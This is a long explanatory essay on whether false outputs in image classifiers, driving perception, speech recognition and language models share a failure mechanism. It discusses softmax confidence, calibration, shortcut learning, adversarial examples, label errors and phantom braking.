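# Whether false outputs in machine perception and in text generation share a failure mechanism

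## Four kinds of false output, and what sharing a mechanism would mean

Computer programs that learn from examples now sort photographs, help drive cars, turn speech into text and answer questions. All of them sometimes produce false outputs, meaning outputs that are untrue of the input or of the world. Engineers and journalists tend to call all of these errors "hallucinations", but people disagree about whether they share a cause. This matters in practice because a common cause would suggest a common fix.

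The four kinds of false output are misclassification, false detection, insertion and confabulation. A misclassification is a wrong label for something that is in the picture, as when a photo app files a husky under "wolf". A false detection registers an object that isn't there, as when a car on an empty road mistakes the shadow of a bridge for an obstacle and brakes hard. Drivers call this phantom braking, a term that covers any unexpected braking with no obstacle apparent to the driver, whatever the cause. Speech researchers use "insertion" for extra words that match nothing in the reference transcript a careful listener would make, as when a dictation program left running through a pause writes a sentence nobody spoke. A confabulation is a fluent, specific and false statement by a language model that has no adequate basis for it, as when a chatbot asked for a quotation supplies one that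 its supposed author never uttered. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) describes how The New York Times found several confabulated or misattributed quotations in *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI reshapes reality.

### How the programs arrive at an output

All four programs, in their current forms, use neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic whose results depend on millions or billions of adjustable numbers. A training procedure gives the network an example, such as a picture labeled "husky", measures how far the output is from the correct one, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. After many examples, the network does well on new inputs that resemble the training examples, but it may not do well on out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike anything in training.

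Training also leaves the network with learned expectations, which are predictions based on patterns in the training data, before the present evidence has any weight. If most wolves in the training pictures stood in snow, snow alone will push the network towards labelling a picture "wolf".

A classifier's last step turns raw scores into numbers that look like probabilities. The usual method raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each raw score and divides each result by the total. Raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 for husky, wolf and fox become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The highest number is the confidence score, and people often read 0.67 as "67 percent likely to be right". That is accurate only if the program is well calibrated, meaning that about 67 of every 100 outputs with that score are correct. The three numbers always add up to one, so even for a picture of a teapot, the program divides the whole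 sum among husky, wolf and fox.

An object detector, such as one that finds cars and pedestrians for a driving system, scores many candidate places in an image and reports those above a threshold. Suppose it gives a car ahead 0.92, a bridge shadow 0.55 and a child half hidden behind a van 0.50. A threshold of 0.6 leaves out both the shadow and the child, while 0.45 includes both. Reporting the shadow is a false positive, and omitting the child is a false negative. Because the shadow scores higher than the child, no threshold avoids both errors, and avoiding them would require a better detector.

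A language model uses the same arithmetic, but its "labels" are tens of thousands of word pieces, and the score for each is the probability that it comes next, given the text so far. The program picks a piece, adds it to the text and runs again. Suppose a model is asked who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, which went to Jon Fosse, and it gives "Haruki" 0.3 and "Jon" 0.2 (invented figures). If the program picks "Haruki", then "Murakami" follows at perhaps 0.99, followed by a sentence about his novels. The scores measure how well each piece continues the text, which is related to whether the sentence is true but is not the same thing. Many recent speech recognisers also write their transcripts piece by piece, with the audio as an additional input, so they have something in common with both groups.

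### Three questions that separate the cases

| Failure | Does the input settle the right answer? | Is "nothing" an allowed output? | Can a person check the error at once? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassification | Usually: the animal is in the picture | No, unless the designers add a way to decline | Yes, by looking at the picture |
| False detection | Usually: the sensors recorded an empty road | Yes, and it is often the right one | Yes, though the car may already have braked |
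| Insertion | Usually: the recording holds speech or silence | Yes, an empty transcript | Only with the recording to hand |
| Confabulation | Often not: the question does not contain the answer | Yes, as words such as "I don't know" | Seldom: it takes an outside source |

The first column matters most for the question of mechanism. When a detector reports a shadow as an object, the camera image contains evidence against the report, and the network uses it poorly. When a language model names the wrong Nobel laureate, the question contains no evidence about the answer, so the model depends on what it retained from training. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) sets the Nobel question beside a case in which a model summarizes an earnings report and writes that a company's revenue exceeded expectations, when according to the article it missed them. Here the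 correct answer was in the input, as it was for the detector. Because a language model can fail in either way, "language models" may already be too coarse a category.

The second column is less settled than it looks. Abstention means declining to answer, label, transcribe or act when confidence is too low. All four programs can in principle abstain, but designers have to build this ability differently in each. A detector leaves its list empty whenever nothing clears the threshold, while a language model has no such separate route, because "I don't know" is one more string of words competing with all the others. United Nations University's *The Concern Around Saying AI ‘Hallucinates’*, an August 2025 essay by Tshilidzi Marwala, is half right in saying that a language model has no built-in way of saying "I don't know", but models do produce it, often enough that *What Hallucinations Have We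 Measured?* (2026) gives expressed uncertainty its own category.

### A wrong label is not a report of something absent

Misclassification and false detection are both machine vision errors, and they are easily confused. *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, a 2025 paper by Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University, gives an example of each. A drone's vision software misclassifies a truck as a tank, and a self-driving car brakes after detecting an object that does not exist.

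When the software labels the truck a tank, it gets the location and rough size right, and only the name is wrong. A car that made this error would still be right to stop. If the software reports a non-existent object, stopping would be a mistake. Raising the threshold far enough removes the non-existent object and leaves a correct report of an empty road. But raising it far enough to remove the "tank" also removes the truck, so the software misses a real obstacle instead of mislabeling it.

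Some researchers have a good reason to group false outputs without regard to their cause. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025) fed six kinds of corrupted perception to simulated cars in more than 18,350 runs to find out which kinds lead to collisions. They put mislabelled and non-existent objects into one class, "phantom perception", and deliberately define hallucinations by their observable effect rather than by the faulty component. This suits their purpose, because the part of the car that plans the route acts on the description of the surroundings it receives, wherever the error arose. But their list also includes delayed perception and regions that the sensors fail to cover, which few people would call hallucinations in a chatbot. Because their classes are defined without reference to causes, putting two errors in the same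 class is not evidence that they share a mechanism.

### The argument that cars and chatbots guess in the same way

Cummings also makes an unusually direct connection between the failures. In 2023, after a period as senior safety adviser at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, she wrote in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* that the AI in vehicles is "based on the same principles as ChatGPT and other large language models". She says both use statistical reasoning to guess what comes next, whether a word or a steering input, and both rely heavily on recent words or actions. For example, a search box completes "now is the time" with "for all good men", and a car may brake when a shadow falls across the road.

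She adds that both systems learned from stored examples, text for the chatbot and labelled images for the car, and that no collection covers every situation. In both, small changes in the input can change the output, such as a different word order in a prompt or a different sun angle on the same stretch of road. She also says that neither system has judgment under uncertainty, and gives the example of a Cruise robotaxi that stopped halfway through a left turn in June 2022 because its software had predicted that an oncoming car would turn. The other car went straight on and hit it. In March 2023, another Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus. Cruise said that a model had estimated where the bus ended from the dimensions of an ordinary bus, and had rejected correct laser measurements.

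The bus is the best example of a possible shared mechanism. A learned expectation overrode good evidence, and the same thing could conceivably happen in a model that summarises an article wrongly. The other examples fit less well. The oncoming car in the left-turn crash was real, so the system failed to predict its path correctly. The shadow is a plausible cause of phantom braking, but the article says that the cause "is still a mystery", so it can't yet be matched to the cause of any other error. Guessing the next steering input also describes the part of a driving system that chooses actions better than it describes a detector, which has to work out what is in the picture now.

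Her later statements widen the claim. The 2025 paper refers to "false object detections, aka hallucinations" and calls for a national programme on hallucinations in "all of connectionist AI", connectionist being an older word for neural networks. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026) she identifies unpredictability as the common trait. A language model's answer changes when the same question is repeated, she says, because neural networks are non-deterministic by design. This seems to be a weaker link between perception and text generation than learned expectation. A chatbot's answers vary largely because the software picks each word piece partly at random from the scored list. A trained detector normally has no such random step, so when it processes the same image again, it will compute the same scores, or very nearly, and make the same mistake.

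### One word, many faults

Opponents of grouping these false outputs together say the grouping rests on the word "hallucination" rather than on evidence, and the word's history supports them. Prospect's *Why I am glad artificial intelligence “hallucinates”* traces the term to models of biological neurons in the 1970s. Pearson (2024), in *Why “Hallucination”?*, reviewed early computing reports and found that the term developed along two lines, with nearly opposite meanings.

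Tait's 1982 Cambridge thesis, *Automatic summarising of English texts*, used the word "hallucination" for a flaw in FRUMP, an earlier program for reading news stories. FRUMP would find in a story something that "fits its expectations, regardless of what the input text actually says". Tait thought that no analysis would probably be better than a wrong one with no sign of trouble, which is an early argument for abstention. FRUMP's expectations were rules that programmers had written by hand. A program can therefore follow its expectations over the evidence without using a neural network, which counts against the view that neural networks as such are the common cause.

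The other line concerns images, where the word was a compliment, or at least a neutral description. Eric Mjolsness used it in a 1985 thesis for a network that made clean fingerprint patterns out of random input, as a step towards cleaning up real prints. Simon Baker and Takeo Kanade used it around 2000 for software designed to invent the missing pixels when enlarging a blurred face.

Error later became the main sense of "hallucination". By Pearson's account, popular histories start with a 2015 blog post by Andrej Karpathy about a text model that made up web addresses, and with a 2018 paper on machine translation. In translation, the word meant output unrelated to the source sentence. According to Liu and colleagues, summarisation researchers then applied it to any statement that the source document did not support, even a true one, and chatbot researchers applied it to fluent statements that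 are false about the world. Liu and colleagues propose to unite these senses by formally defining hallucination as inaccurate modelling of a reference world. In vision, the word came to cover captions and detections of objects that are not there. For *AI Hallucinations* (2024), Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta searched fourteen databases and collected 333 definitions. They found no agreement among them, and some definitions contradicted others.

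Usage has not settled since. Only 35 percent of the recent papers surveyed in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* define hallucination as confident incorrectness. The paper also tested 14 methods on two language models and found that they mostly detect expressed uncertainty, so they give higher scores to "I don't know" than to confident falsehoods. If the word can mislead measurement this badly within text alone, using it for errors in both text and braking is poor evidence that the two are linked. *HalluClear* (2026), a study of agents that operate computer screens, keeps the word but separates errors of perception, such as reporting a button that does not exist, from errors of reasoning, although it notes that the types often occur together.

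Psychiatrists object to the metaphor for different reasons. Maleki and colleagues report that Østergaard and a co-author consider it both stigmatising to people with schizophrenia and inaccurate. Human hallucinations occur without a stimulus, they argue, whereas AI has no sensory perception and its errors come from data and prompts. This second objection is strong for chatbots but weaker for cars, which have sensors. Taken literally, "hallucination" fits the false detection best and the invented quotation worst, which is roughly the reverse of how the public uses the word.

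The most relevant objection comes from Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu, whom Pearson cites. They prefer the term "bullshit" because a chatbot's true and false sentences both come from the same process of producing text that sounds right. If so, there may be no special failure mechanism, only an ordinary process that sometimes produces falsehoods. The same could be said of a classifier, which computes its wrong labels exactly as it computes its right ones. The four kinds of failure would then share a mechanism only in the weak sense that they also share it with every correct output.

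### When one mechanism makes one category

Philosophers of science have worked on a general version of this problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) defines a natural kind as a grouping that reflects the structure of the world rather than human interests. Richard Boyd's influential theory is that members of a kind resemble each other because some mechanism keeps their properties together. On this theory, categories should be split or merged to match the mechanisms. *Homeostatic Property Cluster Theory without Homeostatic Mechanisms* (Onishi and Serpico, 2021) gives examples from psychiatry. Schizophrenia should be split into two disorders if it turns out to have two mechanisms, and major and minor depression should be merged if they turn out to have one.

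Craver (2009) argues in *Mechanisms and natural kinds* that the rule cannot be applied using facts alone, because human convention plays an unavoidable part in deciding when two mechanisms count as the same type. Very abstract descriptions hide real differences between mechanisms, while very detailed ones, in a phrase of his quoted in *In Response to Craver* (2016), "make each particular mechanism a kind unto itself". The right level of detail depends on the purpose of the person sorting. For example, "a trained network gave its highest score to a wrong answer" describes nearly all the errors above, while "the text so far made a famous novelist's name likely" describes only one.

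Whether two failures match is still a matter of fact once someone has chosen the level of description. Three levels are worth distinguishing for false outputs.

At the level of statistical conditions, two failures share a mechanism if the same features of the data and the task make both likely, whatever happens inside the network. Such features include rarity in the training data and a scoring rule that gives a blank answer no more credit than a wrong one. A mathematical proof can establish a shared mechanism at this level, as can an experiment in which both error rates rise as examples grow scarce. Most of Cummings's parallels are at this level.

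The internal step is the point in the computation where the wrong answer overtakes the right one. To show that a detector and a language model share it, researchers would have to trace both networks, find corresponding operations and make each error disappear by altering them. Shared statistical conditions don't guarantee a shared internal step, or vice versa. Onishi and Serpico, drawing on Craver's discussion, give the medical parallels of late syphilis, where one original cause leads to different bodily mechanisms in different settings, and HIV infection, where different original causes can end in the same symptoms.

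The remaining level is the response to a fix, meaning whether a change that reduces one failure also reduces the other. Engineers can test this without understanding either network, but the results need careful interpretation. Raising a threshold cuts the number of reports from any program that scores its outputs, so if it reduces both failures, that is weak evidence that they share a mechanism. A narrow fix that reduces one failure and has no effect on the other is more informative. Even then, someone has to decide what counts as the same fix. A carmaker that adds ten thousand pictures of bridge shadows to its training data and a chatbot company that adds ten thousand pages about minor novelists have both "added the missing examples". On Craver's view, whether that description is too loose depends on what they want to do with the answer.

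## An image classifier gives a confident wrong label

An image classifier with three classes, husky, wolf and fox, might receive a photograph of a husky in snow. The network receives the photograph as a grid of pixels, with three numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue in each pixel. Early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges and patches of colour. Later layers combine these into larger patterns, such as a pointed ear or a stretch of grey fur. Researchers call any pattern the network computes from the picture a feature.

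For each class, the last layer multiplies every feature by a weight set for that class in training, then adds up the results to get a raw score. Pointed ears may count towards both husky and wolf, and a snowy background towards wolf. A raw score can be any number, positive or negative.

The softmax turns raw scores into confidence scores by raising *e* to the power of each raw score and dividing each result by their total. As before, raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 give 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the program outputs "husky". Multiplying the raw scores by five changes the powers of *e* to about 22,026, 148 and 1, which raises the husky's share of the total to 0.993. The picture and the order of the classes stay the same. A network whose last layer had weights five times as large would make this same change, so a high confidence score can come from the scale of the network's arithmetic rather than from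 anything in the picture.

The softmax also discards the overall level of the raw scores, because only the differences between them affect the result. Scores of −98, −99 and −100 give the same 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Even if every raw score is very low, as it might be for a teapot, some class still comes first. Nitsch, Itkina and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Automotive Perception*, give the example of a network that has classes only for pedestrians, cars, trucks and cyclists, and may label a deer a car with high confidence. They attribute this partly to the exponential, which turns modest gaps between scores into large gaps in confidence.

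That program had no correct label for the deer. But classifiers also mislabel many objects whose class is on the list, so the forced choice can't fully explain the errors.

### Pictures unlike anything in training

*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) is the best-known demonstration that an image classifier can assign high confidence to meaningless pictures. It used a version of AlexNet, then a leading classifier, trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. To "evolve" the pictures, a program made random changes to a population of images and kept any image that raised the network's confidence in some class above the previous best.

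When the program built its images from regular patterns, with symmetry and repetition, the median confidence across the classes reached 88.11 percent after 5,000 generations. People could not recognise the objects, but they could often see the connection once they knew the label. The image labelled "starfish" had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the one labelled "baseball" had red stitching on white. When the program changed each pixel independently, producing something like television static, the median was 21.59 percent after 20,000 generations, although images for 45 classes reached 99 percent.

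Nguyen and colleagues' leading explanation is that a classifier learns the boundaries between classes rather than what a typical member of each class looks like. Real starfish photographs may occupy only a small part of the starfish side of the boundary, and a picture far from both those photographs and the boundary still gets a high score. Adding a 1,001st class for fooling images, with 9,000 examples, cut an ImageNet classifier's median confidence on newly evolved images from 88.1 to 11.7 percent. Fifteen rounds of the same treatment did not help a network that reads handwritten digits. A "none of these" output therefore helps in some cases, but the network still has to learn where that class begins.

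The experiment proves that images that fool the network exist, but it is weaker evidence about everyday errors because the program was searching for such images. It gives little indication of how often a camera would record one. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) came closer to the general case with a proof and a set of measurements.

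The proof covers networks made of rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions, and inside each region every raw score is a straight-line function of the pixel values. If all of an image's pixel values are multiplied by a larger and larger number, the image eventually stays in one region, because the regions are convex and finite in number. From then on, the gaps between the raw scores grow in proportion to the multiplier. The top confidence score therefore approaches one, as it does when raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 are multiplied by five and then by fifty. The exceptions are special cases, such as two classes with identical weights in that region.

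Real images can't grow like this, because pixel values have a maximum. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem therefore doesn't apply directly to images, so the evidence for images has to come from measurements. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. Its average top confidence was 0.949 on test pictures of those classes, 0.800 on photographs of house numbers and 0.825 on noise. None of the ten labels could be right for the house numbers or the noise, and an even split of confidence would give each label 0.10.

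They then retrained the network with noise images added, penalising any confidence above an even split across the labels. Average confidence on images of house numbers fell to 0.263, and accuracy on the original task did not suffer. On CIFAR-100, which has similar-looking photographs of other kinds of object, average confidence was 0.764 both before and after. The retrained network lost much of its confidence about plainly foreign pictures but kept nearly all of it about plausible photographs of unlisted things, the group that includes the deer on the road.

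### Familiar objects with misleading cues

Classifiers have also mislabeled cows on beaches, which is a different problem because cows are on the list of labels and the animal is in full view. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, attribute the error to networks having learned to detect grass. They define a shortcut as a decision rule that works on test pictures drawn from the same source as the training pictures, but fails on pictures that differ systematically.

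Their smallest experiment illustrates the definition. They trained a simple three-layer network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but no better than guessing when the experimenters broke the link between shape and position, because it had learned the positions. Shape and position both fitted every training example, so the network could not have learned from the data that shape was the intended rule. The network's design also matters. A convolutional network, which applies the same pattern detectors across the whole picture, could not have used this particular shortcut.

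The same thing happens outside the laboratory. Geirhos and colleagues describe a program that detected pneumonia well in X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly in X-rays from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined this with the rate of pneumonia there. Such a program's confidence scores could look reasonable for years, because the cue does predict the diagnosis in the hospitals that supplied the data.

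Researchers disagree about which cues matter most. Geirhos and colleagues reported that standard networks rely strongly on texture, so they label a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), Burgert, Stoll and colleagues object that forcing a choice between two conflicting cues is a poor way to measure how much a network relies on either. They instead systematically suppressed shape, texture and colour, and tested people as well as networks. Convolutional networks relied mainly on local shape, though newer designs and training methods reduced that reliance. The results also varied by subject, with networks for medical images relying on colour and those for satellite images on texture. This undermines texture bias as a general account of image networks. The stars and moons example still holds, because any cue that predicts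 the label in training can become a shortcut.

### Changes too small to see

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually too slightly for people to notice, so that a network gives a wrong output. Nguyen and colleagues mention a photograph of a lion that is labeled "library" after an imperceptible change. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that the network is responding to real patterns in photographs that people can't see. For years before that, many researchers had treated such errors as quirks of high-dimensional arithmetic.

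The main experiment makes small changes to the pixels of each training picture until an ordinary trained network assigns it to a different class. A picture of a dog, for example, might be changed until the network labels it "cat". The picture still looks like a dog to people, but it is stored under the label "cat", so every label in the new training set looks wrong. A new network is then trained on this set and tested on unaltered photographs.

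The fresh network scored 63.3 percent on CIFAR-10 when the experimenters had chosen the new labels at random, and 43.7 percent when they had used a fixed rule such as "every dog becomes a cat". If the nudges were meaningless, the network should have learned nothing useful about real cats and scored about 10 percent, the rate for guessing among ten classes. A network trained normally scored 95.3 percent.

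The lower figure is more impressive because, under the fixed rule, everything visible in the training pictures pointed to the wrong class, so a network that relied on visible features would have called real dogs cats. Ilyas and colleagues concede, citing work by Gabriel Goh, that with random labels, faint traces of visible features could explain a small part of the score. The explanation also accounts for why an image altered to fool one network often fools others. Networks trained on similar photographs pick up similar invisible patterns.

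On this account, an adversarial example is close to a shortcut that somebody exploits on purpose, and Geirhos and colleagues include nearly invisible patterns among shortcuts. But the account does not cover every case. Ilyas and colleagues themselves note that Preetum Nakkiran built adversarial examples from which a second network could learn nothing general. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots specific to one set of trained weights. So a classifier can mislabel two adversarial images in the same way for different reasons.

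### Pictures with wrong or ambiguous labels

A classifier can also be wrong because the labels it learned from were wrong. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) examines ten widely used test sets. An algorithm flagged suspicious labels, and five paid workers reviewed each one. A label counted as an error if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. In the ImageNet validation set, which researchers commonly use as the test set, they found 2,916 errors among 50,000 labels, or 5.83 percent.

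The errors were mostly systematic, so a network can learn them. On pictures where people had agreed on a corrected label, larger networks matched the original labels more often than smaller ones did and the corrected labels less often, which means they had become better at reproducing the mistakes. A wrong label in a test set instead makes a correct output count as false.

Many other labels are incomplete rather than wrong. One ImageNet picture labeled "sunglasses" also shows a T-shirt and a bubble. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) had people relabel 31,250 ImageNet pictures with every object they could find from ImageNet's list of labels. Of these pictures, 37.9 percent had several valid labels and 4.3 percent had none.

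They then compared classifiers trained on ImageNet with language models that also accept pictures. EVA-02, an ImageNet classifier, was right 90 percent of the time by the new labels, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was right 82 percent of the time. GPT-4o did better on the 1,894 pictures where a single new label contradicted the old one, scoring 38 percent to EVA-02's 27 percent. This fits the idea that EVA-02 had learned ImageNet's labelling habits as well as how to recognize objects. The new labels aren't neutral either, because the annotators saw suggestions from existing models as they worked.

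### How far to trust the confidence score

A wrong label does less harm if it comes with a low confidence score, because a person or another program can act on the score. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) showed that the confidence scores of networks of that period matched their accuracy poorly. They sorted each network's outputs into 15 groups by confidence and measured the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of correct outputs. The average of these gaps, weighted by group size, is the expected calibration error. A 110-layer network had an expected calibration error of 16.53 percent on CIFAR-100, mostly because its confidence was too high.

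The training penalty may explain this overconfidence. For each training picture, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the network's confidence in the correct class. If the picture is a husky and the husky score is listed first, raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 give a penalty of 0.41, while 10, 5 and 0 give 0.007. A network that already gets nearly all its training pictures right can still reduce the penalty by widening the gaps between its scores. Guo and colleagues found that deeper and wider networks were worse calibrated, although they did not claim to have proved the cause.

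Their remedy, temperature scaling, undoes the inflation by dividing every raw score by one number, T, chosen to fit a set of pictures held back from training. With T at 5, scores of 10, 5 and 0 return to 2, 1 and 0, and the confidence drops from 0.993 to 0.67. The calibration error fell from 16.53 to 1.26 percent on CIFAR-100, and from 5.48 to 1.86 percent for a 152-layer network on ImageNet. The label never changes, because division by a positive number keeps the scores in the same order. A husky labelled "wolf" is still labelled "wolf", but with a better-calibrated confidence. The method also doesn't prevent high confidence far from the training data. Hein and colleagues point out that T is fixed, so a sufficiently extreme input will still have scores large enough to produce high confidence after the division.

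Recent image classifiers are generally no longer overconfident on familiar photographs. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found better calibration in the leading models of its day. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three older image networks with three newer ones and found that the newer ones are underconfident, meaning that their accuracy is higher than their confidence scores. ConvNeXt, one of the newer designs, had a calibration error of 0.094, compared with 0.038 for the older and less accurate Vision Transformer. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's error to 0.016.

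Hekler and colleagues also tested the networks on harder pictures, including ImageNet photographs with fog, blur or noise added at five levels of severity. The older networks became more overconfident as the pictures got worse. The newer ones became less accurate, but their calibration error fell, because damage to a picture tends to raise confidence relative to accuracy, which partly offset their initial underconfidence. Temperature scaling disrupted this offset in severe cases. For EVA, a newer network, it increased the calibration error by 0.034 at the highest severity, because the experimenters had chosen T on clean pictures.

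The improvement also didn't carry over to medicine. After retraining on pictures of skin lesions, even the newer designs showed the old pattern, in which calibration error rises along with classification error. Hekler and colleagues take this as a sign that the earlier robustness came from training on vast numbers of similar photographs rather than from network design. Even a foggy ImageNet picture still shows an object from the classifier's list of labels, so these results give little indication of how a newer classifier would handle a deer if its only labels were for road users.

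### What changes when the system can write

Of these failures, only the forced choice strictly needs a closed list. Kisel and colleagues tested models that can answer outside the list. They gave GPT-4o the names of all 1,000 ImageNet classes and told it to pick one. It wrote something else for 5.3 percent of the pictures overall, and for 16.4 percent of those that contained no listed object. Three other models also left the list more often when it included no object in the picture. The ability to write freely therefore loosens the forced choice, but GPT-4o still picked a listed name for more than four in five of the pictures where none fitted, surely partly because it was told to choose from the list.

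Other researchers call these off-list answers hallucinations, but for one of the pictures the off-list answer appears to be the best label. The picture shows a seabird by the water. Its original label was "breakwater", the new annotators chose "albatross" and "mountain", and GPT-4o answered "seagull". ImageNet has no class for seagulls, and Kisel and colleagues use the picture to illustrate how a fixed list forces an assignment. The annotators had to choose from that list, just as a softmax classifier does.

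Label ambiguity also shrinks when a system can write "a T-shirt, sunglasses and a bubble" instead of giving a single label, but plain label errors remain. Northcutt and colleagues found such errors in 2.9 percent of a set of film reviews and 1.35 percent of a set of sound recordings. A model that learns to write from human text will also be trained on false sentences.

Shortcuts don't require a fixed list of labels either. The one in the stars-and-moons example required only that two cues always go together in training, which can happen in any kind of data. Geirhos and colleagues cite a language model that seemed to have learned to reason, but its accuracy fell to chance once experimenters removed superficial correlations from the test. Image classifiers and language models can therefore fail under the same statistical conditions. This doesn't establish that the two networks go wrong at the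 same internal step, because neither experiment examined the network's internal workings.

The case for a shared cause is weaker for the two remaining failures. The proof about distant inputs applies to ReLU networks whose inputs can grow without limit, but a language model reads word pieces from a fixed vocabulary, which can't be scaled up in this way. Most current language models, like many newer image networks, also contain operations that the proof does not cover. The experiment on invisible features relied on tiny changes to pixel values, and text has no close equivalent because swapping one word piece for another is a visible change. Language models may well have counterparts to both problems, but showing this would take separate evidence.

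Miscalibration occurs in both image and text models. Guo and colleagues found it in networks that sort news articles and film reviews, and temperature scaling helped there too. For one set of news articles, the calibration error fell from 8.02 to 4.11 percent. Those networks were still choosing from a list of labels. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025) tested models that take images as input and write text, and asked them to state their confidence in words. It found that most of the models tuned to follow instructions or to reason in text were systematically overconfident, with calibration errors above 0.25 in the majority of settings. Unlike a softmax score, a written "90 percent" is part of the generated text, so the model can get it wrong in the same way as any other statement it writes.

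## A car brakes for an object that is not there

A false detection is only one possible cause of phantom braking. A car may brake hard on what looks like a clear road because its software mistook a bridge shadow for a truck, or because it misjudged a real cyclist. To tell which happened, investigators have to find out which part of the software triggered the braking.

### From the sensors to the brakes

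One of the fullest public descriptions of these parts comes from the investigation of a fatal crash. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates serious transport accidents, explained in detail how the car's software worked.

The car's main sensors were a lidar on the roof, which measured distances by timing reflections of laser light, eight radars, which did the same with radio waves, and eleven cameras. A detector combined their data into a list of objects and labeled each one "vehicle", "pedestrian", "bicyclist" or "other". A tracker followed each object over time and calculated its speed and heading. A prediction stage generated possible paths for the object, and a planner changed the car's course or speed if one of those paths crossed the car's own.

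A false object can come from the sensors. *MirrorGuard* (2026) tests a defence against attackers who use mirrors to fool lidar. In its simulations, a tilted reflective board makes the lidar record points where nothing stands, and a detector called CenterPoint labels the cluster a car. Because the recording is false, even an excellent detector might report a car. This failure is more like a language model repeating an error from a document in its prompt than inventing a quotation.

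The detector can also report a false object when the recording is accurate. If it gives a patch of shadow an overconfident score, as image classifiers do with unfamiliar pictures, that score can pass the threshold for reporting an object. Cummings lists several proposed explanations, including overconfidence, partly visible objects, shadows, and low sun that washes out the camera image, but finds no consensus among researchers.

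A car can brake because of a wrong prediction even when it has not detected a false object. The Washington Post's *Tesla drivers report a surge in 'phantom braking'* (2022), an analysis of federal complaint data, describes cars braking for "imagined hazards" such as oncoming traffic on two-lane roads. Oncoming traffic on a two-lane road is usually real, so the software may have detected the other car correctly and wrongly predicted that it would cross the centre line.

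The planner may also slow the car when nothing is in the way. Uber's car was already slowing slightly before it hit the pedestrian, because its route included a right turn at the next junction. A mistake about the road could also slow a car. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (2026) tests how well driving systems find their lane under 14 kinds of illusion, grouped into road damage, traffic obstruction, reflections and shadows. A shadow might therefore make a car misjudge where its lane runs, and so affect its speed, without being detected as an object.

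Some cars no longer have such clear stages. Cummings describes systems in which machine learning maps raw sensor data directly to steering and braking. Such a car could brake for a shadow without producing a list of objects that investigators could check, and it would be hard to say whether a false detection had occurred.

### One error in a million frames

Even a very accurate detector makes mistakes regularly, because it runs all the time. At 10 frames a second, a car processes 36,000 frames an hour. If a false obstacle appears in one frame per million, the car detects one about every 28 hours of driving. Someone who drives for an hour a day would encounter one roughly once a month. A fleet of 695,000 cars, each driven for an hour a day, would detect about 25,000 a day.

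An obvious remedy is to ignore an obstacle until it has appeared in several frames in a row. If errors in different frames were independent and each had a one-in-a-million chance, the chance of three in a row would be one in 10<sup>18</sup>. At 10 frames a second, that would happen about once in three billion years.

But errors caused by a shadow aren't independent. A tenth of a second later the shadow is still on the road with nearly the same shape, and the same network computes nearly the same scores. Suppose that a false detection still starts once in 28 hours, but that each false frame has a 90 percent chance of leading to another. Then 81 percent of the false detections last for three frames, and one passes the check about every 34 hours. The check removes a fifth of the errors instead of practically all of them. Waiting for two more frames also delays braking for real obstacles by 0.2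 seconds, in which a car at 65 mph travels nearly six metres.

Such a check still helps against brief disturbances. Schneier on Security's *Split-Second Phantom Images Fool Autopilots* reports tests in which researchers inserted false images into video visible to driver-assistance systems. An image had to last 0.42 seconds to fool a Tesla reliably, while an eighth of a second was enough to fool a Mobileye device. The Tesla's software may have waited longer before accepting an object, which would explain the difference, but the timings alone don't prove this.

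*MirrorGuard* describes a false detection with a lasting cause, a mirror. As scan after scan contained the false car, the tracker's estimate of the probability that it existed rose to nearly one. With the board tilted at 45 degrees, all 88 stop messages in the attack runs named a false object. When the experimenters switched off the reflection and left the board in place, the vehicle did not stop.

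As the simulated car came closer, the visible part of the false car shrank and its score fell below 0.35. The tracker then deleted it, even though each scan still contained between 104 and 278 false points. Waiting for more frames would have given the tracker more of the same false evidence. The paper's proposed defence removes false points before they can form an object. At 45 degrees, it removed 98.89 percent of them, and the few left never formed a track. All of this took place in a simulator with a deliberately placed mirror, so the results don't show how often reflections stop cars on real roads.

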